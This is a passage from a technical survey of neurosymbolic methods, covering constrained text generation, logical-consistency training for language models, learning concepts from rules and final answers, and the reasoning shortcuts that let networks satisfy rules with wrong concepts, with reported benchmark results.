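*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeLaTo, a system that estimates the second factor with a hidden Markov model, an older and simpler kind of sequence model for which the sum is feasible to compute. At each position, the hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the current token and the next state. Its predictions about the rest of the text therefore depend only on the current state, not on all the earlier words. GeLaTo trains the hidden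 Markov model on text sampled from the language model, then uses it to enforce the constraint while the language model guides the wording.

GeLaTo handles only required keywords, whereas Ctrl-G (Zhang et al., 2024) accepts any constraint expressed as a finite automaton. Ctrl-G pairs the language model with a companion hidden Markov model. Before generating text, it works backwards from the last position to calculate the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint, given each combination of hidden state and automaton state. For a text of n tokens, an automaton with m transitions and a companion with h hidden states, the computation grows as n × m × h². The companion doesn't need retraining when the constraint changes, but each language model needs its own.

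Both systems guarantee the constraint even with a poor companion model, because they assign zero probability to any token that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy. The quality of the text does depend on the companion, and in the GeLaTo experiments quality improved as the companion matched the language model more closely.

GeLaTo included every required concept in all its sentences on CommonGen, where the task is to write a sentence containing three to five given concepts. With a version of GPT-2 trained on the task, it scored 34.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference sentences. A search-based method scored 28.2 and included all the concepts 97.9% of the time. Ctrl-G was also tested on story editing, with required phrases, length limits, or both. It combined a language model of 7 billion parameters with a companion model of about 2 billion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received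 the constraints as instructions. Human raters who didn't know the constraints rated the writing from 1 to 5, and the last column counts texts that met the constraints and scored above 3.

| Task and system | Average quality | Constraints met | Constraints met and good quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story, GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continuing a story, Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Inserting a passage, GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
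| Inserting a passage, Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 is several generations old, so the gap may be smaller with current models, but instructions still provide no guarantee.

For grammars, SHIM, a system by Özgü and colleagues, estimates the second factor without modelling the whole language. From 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar, it records the parser's state at every token and whether the finished text was valid, then trains a small classifier to predict validity from the state and the candidate token. On grammars for bit-vector formulas and database queries, the KL divergence from exact conditioning, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was four to five times lower than with masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, whereas ASAp, which corrects the distribution by repeated sampling, took up to 20 times as long. A lower divergence means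 that the output follows the language model's own probabilities more closely, but it does not show whether a database query answers the user's question.

### Approximating the model around one text

The pseudo-semantic loss of Ahmed and colleagues applies the semantic loss to an approximation of the model. The method first samples a complete text, such as "He hates dogs". For each position, it calculates how probable each token in the vocabulary would be if the rest of the text stayed the same. It then uses these probabilities and treats the positions as independent, so that a circuit can compute the probability that the constraint holds. Training raises this probability but doesn't guarantee that the model's output will satisfy the constraint. The approximation describes only texts close to the sample.

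*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) uses the same approximation to generate text without further training. Its method, Gen-C, has four steps.

1. Sample a draft ỹ from the language model without any constraint.
2. Build the local approximation around the draft and condition it on the constraint α with a circuit.
3. Sample a valid text y from the result. With "hates" forbidden, "He hates dogs" might become "He loves dogs".
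4. Repeat this for many drafts, give each valid text a weight, and draw the final answer in proportion to the weights.

The weight is

w = p(y) × p_y(ỹ) / ( p(ỹ) × p_ỹ(y | α) )

where p is the language model's probability and p_y and p_ỹ are the local approximations around y and ỹ. It favours valid texts that the language model considers probable and corrects for those that the third step produces too often. Every answer satisfies the constraint, but the probabilities match exact conditioning only in the limit of many samples.

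Both methods were tested on 12-by-12 Warcraft maps with a network that generates the route one step at a time. Oversampling draws many routes from the network and resamples from them without using the rule.

| Method | Valid route | Lowest-cost route |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| Trained with pseudo-semantic loss | 79.0% | 66.0% |
| Oversampling | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Gen-C | 100% | 78.1% |

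On Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, the pseudo-semantic loss raised a small network's accuracy from 22.4% to 28.2%. Llama 3 8B, an open language model, solved every puzzle with Gen-C, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9% without it. That comparison is weak evidence about the language models themselves, because each puzzle has only one valid solution and any method that enforces the rules must find it.

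### When the constraint is stricter than the language

Distorting the model's distribution is a particular problem when the constraint excludes correct answers. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that checks syntax and types as a model writes TypeScript, a programming language. The tool supports most of the language but not, for example, forward references, where a program uses something before defining it. When a model is about to write a forward reference, the tool blocks it, which pushes the model towards code it would rarely write.

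The six models almost always solved more problems without constraints. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-32B passed all the tests for 82.3% of the problems without the tool and 72.3% with it, at the least random setting. Some constrained runs reached the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens before finishing, but these made up only 3.5% of the total, so most of the additional failures were programs that the model had finished.

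After the models were trained on code that the tool accepts, fewer runs hit a limit and the gap narrowed. In a separate experiment with syntax rules alone, complete rules increased the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete rules reduced that share by up to 97%. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024. If the gain keeps shrinking as models grow, complete syntax rules would add little to the strongest current models, which make few syntax errors, but incomplete rules could still block correct programs.

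### Constraints on meaning

Automata and grammars describe form, which a program can check from the characters alone. Suppose a language model describes pictures from the dashboard camera, and a designer restates the driving rule as "a text that contains 'pedestrian' must also contain 'stop'". An automaton can enforce this without exception, but it would accept "Someone is crossing, so drive on" and reject "There is no pedestrian, so drive on". Applying the original rule requires a reliable way to tell whether a text reports a pedestrian. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) argues that style, safety and persona also have no simple logical definition. TRACE keeps the hidden Markov model but uses it to estimate probabilities for such attributes instead of enforcing rules.

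A constraint on form can sometimes substitute for one on meaning. Ahmed and colleagues used a list of banned words to reduce toxic language in both of their studies. The table gives the share of prompts for which an automated scorer rated at least one of several continuations toxic. They added the pseudo-semantic loss to SGEAT, which trains a model on its own non-toxic texts. The two models' figures are not comparable because they come from different set-ups.

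| Model and method | All prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-2 with SGEAT | 14.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-2 with SGEAT and pseudo-semantic loss | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, banned words masked | 12.5% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with Gen-C | 11.0% | 28.0% |

Masking blocks a slur only when the model is about to write it, and by then the sentence may already be hostile. Gen-C takes the whole sentence into account and reduces toxicity on toxic prompts about twice as much as masking does. More than a quarter of those prompts still led to toxic text, even though Gen-C blocked every banned word.

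In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) use logical symbols to represent statements such as "an albatross is a bird". Each symbol's probability is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. Rules connect the statements. For example, if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal, and a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Models often break such rules. Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

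Training then uses the ordinary semantic loss. If the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" 0.3, the rule that the first implies the second has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and training raises this probability. In the first experiment, the researchers trained Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven entities and tested it on facts about 85. They withheld facts that appeared only as conclusions of rules. ConCoRD, the main alternative, uses a solver to change inconsistent answers after the model gives them. F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for how few of the statements are true.

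| Method | Implications obeyed | F1 on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw without further training | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on the facts | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Training with facts and rules | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Ordinary training failed because about 90% of the statements were false, and the model learned to label nearly everything false. With 75% of the training facts supplied, including conclusions, ordinary training did as well as training with rules (both scored 0.98 on implications).

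The choice of rules mattered more in a second experiment, with Llama 2 7B. Training on implications alone raised the model's consistency on implications to 0.99, but its score for negation fell to 0.01, meaning that it gave a statement and its negation the same answer almost every time. Training on both kinds of rule raised its average over six measures of accuracy and consistency from 0.41 to 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the 70B model without this training. Calanzone and colleagues report no harm to fluency, but the 7B model's perplexity rose from 52.3 to 62.2, which means it became worse at predicting ordinary text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 0.52 to 0.78 and perplexity did not change.

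The method still provides no guarantee, and it assumes that the answers are independent given the model's internal state. It also depends on the wording of the questions, so training used several formats. A model that answers "yes" to a question about albatrosses may still contradict that answer when it writes a paragraph about seabirds.

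## Learning hidden concepts from rules and final answers

The standard test of distant supervision is MNIST addition, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced in *DeepProbLog* (2018). The system has the rule of addition and the sum of the digits in each pair of images, but no labels for the individual digits.

A sum of 0 or 18 leaves only one possible pair of digits, while a sum of 8 leaves nine. If all digits are equally common, an average of 6.7 of the 100 possible pairs fit the sum, so a single example rarely determines which digit an image shows. But images of a 3 are paired with many different digits across the examples, and reading them as 3 is the simplest way to fit all those sums.

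### Adding up every explanation

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The extension lets a neural network supply those probabilities. The program for MNIST addition has two lines. One states that a network gives the probability that an image shows each digit from 0 to 9. The other is the rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2

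The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and", so images X and Y add up to Z if X shows N1, Y shows N2, and Z is the sum of N1 and N2.

During training, the program works backwards from the known sum to every pair of digits that would produce it. If p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the two images, the likelihood of the sum n is

P(n) = Σ p₁(a) × p₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = n

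Suppose the sum is 3. For the first image, the network gives probability 0.1 to the digit 0, 0.4 to 1, 0.1 to 2, 0.1 to 3 and 0.3 to 7. For the second, it gives 0.1 to 0, 0.1 to 1, 0.3 to 2, 0.4 to 3 and 0.1 to 8. Four pairs of digits add up to 3.

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.67 |
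| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.06 |

The likelihood is 0.18, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 1.71. This is the semantic loss for the formula "the digits add up to 3", and DeepProbLog computes it with a compiled circuit.

The gradient passes back from the circuit through the digit probabilities to the network's weights and pushes every digit's probability towards its share of the total. For the first image, the probability of 1 rises from 0.4 towards 0.67, while that of 7 falls towards zero because 7 cannot be part of a sum of 3. For the second image, 3 initially had the highest probability, but training lowers it from 0.4 towards 0.22 and raises the probability of 2 from 0.3 towards 0.67.

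### What the early experiments found

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network that classified each pair of images directly into one of the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog was just under four percentage points more accurate. With 300 pairs, it got 67.2% of test sums right and the direct network got 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. With 150 examples of two-digit addition, DeepProbLog got 72.7% right and the direct network got 0.8%.

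The digit reader can also be reused without further training. The researchers trained it on one-digit sums, then put it into a program for adding two-digit numbers, which got 93.4% of the sums right. A system trained on two-digit sums got 95.2%, which is not significantly different.

A program can also describe faults in the data. When the researchers replaced 80% of the labels with random numbers, the direct network's accuracy fell to 8.8% and DeepProbLog's to 46.4%. They then added a rule that a label may be random, with a probability that the system learns. DeepProbLog's accuracy rose to 73.2%, and it estimated that 80.3% of the labels were random.

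The hidden concept can also be a decision within a procedure, rather than something visible in a picture. Another experiment used bubble sort, which repeatedly compares two neighbouring numbers in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The program left out the decision whether to swap, and a network learned it from unsorted lists and their sorted versions. Even when the training lists had only two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error.

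### Abductive learning

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Abductive learning uses it to produce the missing labels. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the basic loop:

1. The network predicts a value for each concept.
2. A logic program checks whether those values and the rules together give the known answer.
3. If they do not, the program revises the values until they do.
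4. The network trains on the revised values as if they were true labels, and the loop starts again.

The revision usually stays as close as possible to the network's own prediction. In the example above, the most likely reading is 1 and 3, which add up to 4 instead of 3. Changing one digit fixes the sum, giving either 1 and 2 or 0 and 3. Since 1 and 2 is more probable, the network trains on the pseudo-labels "1" and "2".

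If the images really show 0 and 3, both pseudo-labels are wrong, and the network trains on them with full weight. DeepProbLog would also give the most weight to 1 and 2 here, but would leave 22% on the correct pair. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* warns that later rounds can reinforce such a mistake, because the next prediction comes from a network that has already learned it. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) studies which of several consistent explanations training settles on, and when it can no longer switch to another.

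One way to reduce the risk of early mistakes is to improve the network's first guesses. In the general version of the method, which *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025) applies to genetics, the network trains on some labelled examples before moving on to unlabelled ones. This reduces the saving in annotation.

Seibt and colleagues tested a closely related method that commits to one explanation. When they trained a network on only the most probable digits for each sum of two four-digit numbers, it got 33% of test sums right on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points. When they weighted all the explanations by their probabilities, it got 93% right. Committing to one explanation is a risk in abductive learning too, but the method needs no gradient through the logic, so it can use any reasoning program that can propose a consistent revision.

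### Scallop and NeurASP

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) replaces DeepProbLog's Prolog-based language with one based on Datalog, a simpler logic language from database research. To reduce the work, it can keep only the k most probable proofs of an answer, and the user can set k. In the sum of 3, k = 1 would keep only 1 and 2 and put the likelihood at 0.12, k = 2 would give 0.16, and k = 4 would give the exact 0.18. The default is k = 1, which Li and colleagues found to work best for many applications, even though it gives all the credit to one proof. Seibt and colleagues' result suggests that k = 1 is not safe for every task.

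Scallop's most striking result is on a simplified Pac-Man game played on a 5-by-5 grid. The system receives the game as an image and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal without meeting an enemy. A network classifies each cell's contents, and a short program finds a safe path. After 50 training games, the system succeeded 99.4% of the time, while a purely neural system succeeded 84.9% of the time after 50,000 games. But the neural system had to learn the rules of movement and how to plan a route, whereas Scallop was given both, along with an image already divided into cells.

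*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) uses a different logic language, answer set programming, which can express rules with exceptions. For example, a car is normally bigger than a person, so if a detected car is smaller than the person next to it, the program can infer that the car is a toy. Instead of building a circuit to compute the sum, NeurASP uses a solver to list every solution that fits the label.

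This is why NeurASP trained faster than DeepProbLog on MNIST addition, although the 2019 version of DeepProbLog avoids most of the repeated compilation by reusing one circuit for each of the 19 sums. NeurASP becomes slow when there are many solutions to list, and Yang and colleagues describe it as a prototype that does not scale well.

### Narrowing the candidates with similar images

DeepProbLog treats each training example separately when it lists the possible digits. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, which also compares examples with each other. CLIPPER assumes that two images probably show the same thing if a network represents them by similar lists of numbers.

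Suppose the digits in one pair of images add up to 8 and those in another pair add up to 2. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, but only three add up to 2, and in all three the first digit is 0, 1 or 2. If the first images of the two pairs look alike, the first digit in the pair that adds up to 8 must also be 0, 1 or 2, which reduces its nine candidates to three.

But similarity can mislead. If the same image also resembles one from a pair with sum 16, where both digits must be at least 7, no candidate remains. CLIPPER therefore chooses which similarities to use by solving an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. The solver discards as many candidates as it can while leaving at least one for every training example. An existing system such as Scallop then trains on the remaining candidates. In tests on sums of three digits, CLIPPER removed about a fifth of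 the candidates and kept the correct one in 89% to 96% of cases. It added roughly one second to each pass through the training data.

Naik and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 16 benchmarks. The table gives some of the results for Scallop, with the version of CLIPPER that learns its image representations during training. ABLSim is a form of abductive learning that also uses similarity between images. The figures in the first four rows are the percentage of individual images classified correctly. In the photographs, each of ten kinds of object stands for a digit.

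| Task and training examples | Scallop | Scallop with CLIPPER | ABLSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of three digits, 100 | 43.5 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Sums of three digits, full data | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Sums of three photographs, 10,000 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| Sums of four photographs, 10,000 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 35.6 |
| Matching descriptions to videos, 500 | 26.4 | 74.9 | not tested |

The last row shows Scallop's largest gain, 48 percentage points. Each video shows a game character, and its label lists the character's actions in order but not when each one happens. The system has to learn which action each frame shows, and it is tested on choosing the list of actions that fits a video. Dolphin, another system of this kind, improved by 53 points on the same task.

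These gains are not typical. The video results come from a single run, and with 250 training videos instead of 500, Scallop improved by only two points. On sums of three digits with 100 examples, the standard deviation between runs was 14 points without CLIPPER and 22 with it. With the full set of digit images, Scallop already made almost no errors, and on the photographs CLIPPER made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Pruning seems to help most when the labels leave many possibilities open and there are too few training examples to eliminate them.

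### How much the rule contributes

In MNIST addition, the rule replaces the missing digit labels. Without the rule, the label "8" is just the name of one of 19 categories and gives no information about either image. The direct network in the 2019 comparison learned to sort pairs into those categories, but it had no output for a single digit. The comparison therefore measures how much the definition of addition helps a network with the same images and labels.

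All of these methods need a rule. Without one, DeepProbLog and NeurASP would have no explanations to add up, abductive learning would have nothing to check its predictions against, and CLIPPER would have no candidates to remove.

Without the final answers, though, the rule is not enough. Manhaeve and colleagues also trained a network on unlabeled sets of three images, where the third showed the sum of the first two. The network soon classified every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. It learned the digits reliably only after they added a strong penalty for predicting the same digit too often.

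When systems learn from final answers, having the rule as well can help most on unfamiliar cases. Colamonaco and colleagues trained systems on single images of up to three digits, labelled only with their sum. On combinations of digits that had appeared in training, the best neural network got 98.9% of sums right and DeepObjectLog, which has the addition rule, got 94.3%. On new combinations, DeepObjectLog got 90.0% and the best neural network got 52.3%. A system with the same rule but no way of separating the objects got only 35.8%, so the rule alone was not enough. DeepObjectLog identified the digits in the new combinations with only 65.5% accuracy, so some of its correct sums came from wrong digits.

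## Correct rules satisfied by wrong concepts

In a reasoning shortcut, a network trained only on final answers gives correct labels and satisfies the rule, but its concepts do not mean what their names suggest. Suppose a network is trained on pictures labelled "stop" or "go", with the rule that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the network reports a red light whenever the picture shows a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever it shows a red light, its answers are still correct because either concept leads to "stop".

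The mistake appears once someone uses the same network with another rule. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| In the picture | Network reports | Car does | Ambulance does | Ambulance should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
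| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | go | stop |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stop | stop | go |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The car is right in all four cases. The ambulance drives at a person crossing the road and waits at a red light when the street is empty.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues' 2023 analysis describes what a network has learned as a remapping α, a function from the concepts that are really in the input to the concepts that the network reports. If β(c) is the label that the rule gives to a combination of concepts c, the number of shortcuts is

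(number of remappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data) − 1

The subtraction removes the intended remapping, the one that leaves every concept unchanged. The formula assumes that each input shows its concepts unambiguously, that the concepts determine the label, and that the network treats all inputs with the same concepts alike. It counts only remappings that the network can represent.

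In the driving task, one combination of concepts means "go" and three mean "stop". A remapping that preserves the labels must keep the "go" combination unchanged, but it can map each "stop" combination to any of the three "stop" combinations. There are 3³ = 27 such remappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. The swap is one of them. Another maps every "stop" combination to the one with both a pedestrian and a red light. In general, a label shared by M combinations multiplies the number of remappings by M to the power M.

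The XOR task shows how much the network's design matters. Its label is 0 for the bit combinations 00 and 11, and 1 for 01 and 10. A network that reads both bits at once can mistake any combination for the other one with the same label and still get the label right. Of the 256 possible ways to read the four combinations, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 therefore preserve the label. One of these is the correct reading, and the other 15 are shortcuts. For example, one shortcut reads both 01 and 10 as 01 and reads 00 and 11 correctly.

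If one shared network reads each bit separately, it has only four options: keep the bit, flip it, always report 0, or always report 1. The two constant options make every predicted label 0, which is wrong for 01 and 10. Keeping the bit is the intended solution, so flipping it is the only shortcut, and both fit the labels equally well.

Changing the method of enforcement does not remove these shortcuts. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks all agree with ordinary logic when the concepts are exactly true or false, so they all allow the same shortcuts. When two remappings each fit the labels, a probabilistic system can in principle also fit the labels with any mixture of the two.

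### Why more data may not help

The count depends on which combinations of concepts occur in training, so adding more pictures of the same combinations doesn't change it. Even training on every combination may not prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues tested this on digit addition and on a three-bit version of XOR, where the label says whether the number of ones is odd. For each method, they trained networks until 30 of them fitted the labels almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, all of these networks had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, 97% had done so with DeepProbLog, 83% with the semantic loss and 100% with logic tensor networks.

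When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero for both tasks and all three methods, because no shortcut then fits all the labels. Flipping three bits turns an odd number of ones into an even number, so the shortcut that still works with two bits gives wrong labels with three. In digit addition, a pair that sums to 0 forces a shared network to recognize 0 correctly, and pairs of 0 with another digit then force it to recognize the other digits correctly.

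That argument fails if the necessary pairs are missing. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues give an example with only two kinds of training pair, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. More pictures of these two pairs would not help, but adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would. The first new sum determines the value of 5, and the other sums then determine the values of 4, 3 and 2.

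MNIST-EvenOdd is a larger dataset with the same defect. Its training examples cover 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. Since 4 + 8 and 9 + 3 are both 12, a network can classify 4 as 9 and 8 as 3 and still get the sums right, provided it changes the other even digits to match. When Marconato and colleagues used the semantic loss and processed each digit separately, they measured an F1 score of 99.3% on the sums and 0.2% on the digits.

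### When labels determine the concepts

Concepts are identifiable if only the intended ones fit the labels. This is easiest when the rule gives each combination of concept values a different label. With two binary concepts A and B, the label 2A + B takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label determines both concepts. The label "A or B" is true for three of the four combinations, so a true label determines neither concept.

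Few practical rules are as informative as 2A + B, but the training data and the network's design can partly compensate. Marconato and colleagues report a 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and others for tasks where the count of shortcuts is zero. In these tasks, any model that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts, provided that dividing its probability between two combinations of concepts with different labels always makes it less certain of the label. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet this condition, as do logic tensor networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

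The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. The overview also covers three learnability studies on how far a small error on the labels limits the error on the concepts.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) studied a single classifier applied separately to each of k inputs. Their condition is that when all k inputs show the same concept, the rule gives a different label for each concept. Addition meets this condition because two 3s and two 4s have different sums, but XOR does not because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. When the condition holds, the concept error is at most of the order of the label error to the power 1/k. For pairs of digits, a label error of 1% therefore allows a concept error of around 10%, up to a constant factor, and halving the concept error takes roughly four times as many examples. When the condition fails, a classifier can get every label right and every concept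 wrong. The guarantee also requires the inputs in each example to be independent of one another. Addition can therefore satisfy the condition and still have shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd, where the inputs are dependent because an even digit never appears with an odd one.

Yang, Wei and others (2024) analyse networks that can represent any remapping. They define a rule's knowledge complexity as the number of concept combinations that a label rules out, averaged over the training labels. In the driving task, "go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one, so if half the pictures have each label, the complexity is 2. The highest possible value is 3, one less than the number of combinations. Whenever a rule's complexity is below its maximum, some network has no label error but unlimited concept error (measured by the logarithmic loss). The complexity of addition is also below its maximum,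 so the favourable result for addition depends on using one classifier for each digit separately.

He and Li (2025) turn the learning task into a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that satisfy a list of conditions. They show that the concepts can be learned if and only if this problem has a single solution. If it has several, the error that remains with infinite data depends on how much the solutions disagree.

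### Checking a task before training

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a similar formulation to find out how hard it is to check for shortcuts. In one example, four symbols stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules are that the first and last add up to 3, and so do the middle two. Even if each digit must appear exactly once, eight readings satisfy the rules, and the seven unintended ones are shortcuts.

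One way to test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts and check whether the rules still hold. If any swap leaves every rule satisfied, there is a shortcut. But the test can miss shortcuts that change more than two concepts at once. For example, suppose each symbol in a sequence of three must be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping the readings of any two digits breaks a rule, but reading 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 2 and 0 breaks none.

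Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative reading is enough to show that a task has a shortcut, and it is easy to verify, but no known algorithm can quickly rule out every alternative for every set of rules. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like counting the solutions of a logical formula, and finding the smallest set of extra facts that would remove them is NP-hard.

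The tasks researchers use today are small enough to check for shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues took eight from rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and others built in 2024 to study shortcuts in arithmetic, visual logic and driving. A solver searched each task in about half a second or less, stopping if it reached 10,000 readings. For MNIST-EvenOdd it found 35 shortcuts, and a count by hand gives the same number. How the network reads a 4 determines how it must read every other even digit, and six choices keep all of them between 0 and 9. How it reads a 9 likewise determines the other odd digits, again with six choices, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to read the full set of digits, including the intended one. If no two digits may share a reading, only one shortcut remains, which reads every even digit as an odd one and vice versa.

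In both driving tasks, the number of shortcuts counted reached the limit of 10,000. The researchers then tried to remove the shortcuts by adding facts that each state what one symbol means. The arithmetic tasks needed one or two such facts. BDD-OIA, a set of real dashboard scenes, needed one for each of its 21 symbols, so the rules did nothing to determine the meanings. In SDD-OIA, the other driving task, at least 10,000 shortcuts remained with both methods the researchers tried for choosing facts. The driving results are probably too pessimistic, because the constraints came from only a few synthetic examples and a full training set could rule out more interpretations of the symbols.

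The rsbench suite also includes countrss, a program that estimates the number of shortcuts. It writes the conditions on a remapping as a logical formula and approximately counts the formula's solutions. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, the program assumes that the network processes objects separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large.

The direct way to test a trained network is to compare its concepts with annotations. One summary measure, concept collapse, is the share of concept values that the network never outputs. It detects when a network merges several digits into one, but not when it swaps 0 and 1. Without annotations, a designer can train several networks and compare their concepts. Disagreement between networks that all predict the labels well suggests shortcuts, but agreement does not rule them out.

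### Concept labels and additional tasks

The most direct remedy is to annotate concepts and train on those annotations as well. How many annotations this takes depends on how freely the network can combine concepts. In the worst case, annotators would have to cover every combination, because a flexible network can learn the annotated ones correctly and still use a shortcut for the rest.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on BDD-OIA, where a system predicts which of four actions are possible from 21 concepts. DeepProbLog alone had an F1 score of 71.4% on the actions and 39.4% on the concepts. Adding concept annotations raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%, so the system predicted actions slightly better with the shortcut than with the intended concepts. Part of the problem was that many pictures that allowed a left turn lacked annotations for the concepts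 that would justify it, and the network learned to leave those concepts out.

Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts. Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9. If the product is also 20, the digits must be 4 and 5, although the labels do not reveal which is which. On a small set of digit pairs, systems trained only on sums had concept scores of almost zero, and those trained only on products scored between 38% and 78%. Training on both raised the score to at least 98% for all three methods.

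The second task has to separate the right concepts. In the overview's example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a model trained to predict both the sum and whether the first digit is larger can still learn a shortcut. Each extra task also needs its own labels, and nobody has a general method for designing one.

Sometimes an extra rule is enough to rule out the wrong concepts. For example, if the rules say that red and green lights exclude each other, a network that calls a pedestrian a red light breaks them when the picture also shows a green light. Marconato and colleagues suggest this for the driving task but list no experiments that test it. An expert has to find the missing rule, and there may be no such rule, as with addition, whose definition is already complete.

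### Separate objects and reconstruction

Processing objects separately needs no annotations, and it removed every shortcut in the experiments with complete data, but it requires knowing where the objects are. This is easy for digits in separate images. A street scene needs outlines of the pedestrians and traffic lights, either drawn by people or produced by a detector that makes mistakes. The effort would be worthwhile for the simplified driving rule, because the 26 shortcuts would disappear if the "pedestrian" output could depend only on pedestrians and the "red light" output only on traffic lights.

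A reconstruction penalty makes the network recreate the input from its concepts and a separate description of style, such as handwriting. This discourages merging different digits into one concept, because a network that labels both 2 and 5 as 4 lacks the information to redraw the right digit. It does not discourage swapping labels, because the network can learn to draw a 5 whenever it outputs a 4. The penalty also requires training a second network, and recreating a whole street scene is much harder than recreating a digit.

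Another penalty, which needs fewer resources, encourages the network to use all concept values about equally often, measured by entropy. This also discourages merging, but without a guarantee, and it is misleading if some concepts are rare. On BDD-OIA it raised the concept score from 39.4% to 48.1% without lowering the action score.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a small number of labelled examples throughout training. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers z, and each concept c has a prototype m_c, the average of the lists for its labelled examples. The probability of a concept depends on how close the image is to each prototype:

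p(c) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²)

where the sum runs over all the alternatives c′. When the rule pushes an unlabelled image towards a permitted answer, the image moves most strongly with respect to the concepts it already resembles. In an ordinary network, the correction for an unlabelled image takes no account of its resemblance to the labelled ones.

They compared this with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. All the networks processed each digit separately. The table gives the F1 score on the digits, where 1 is perfect.

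| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and those labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

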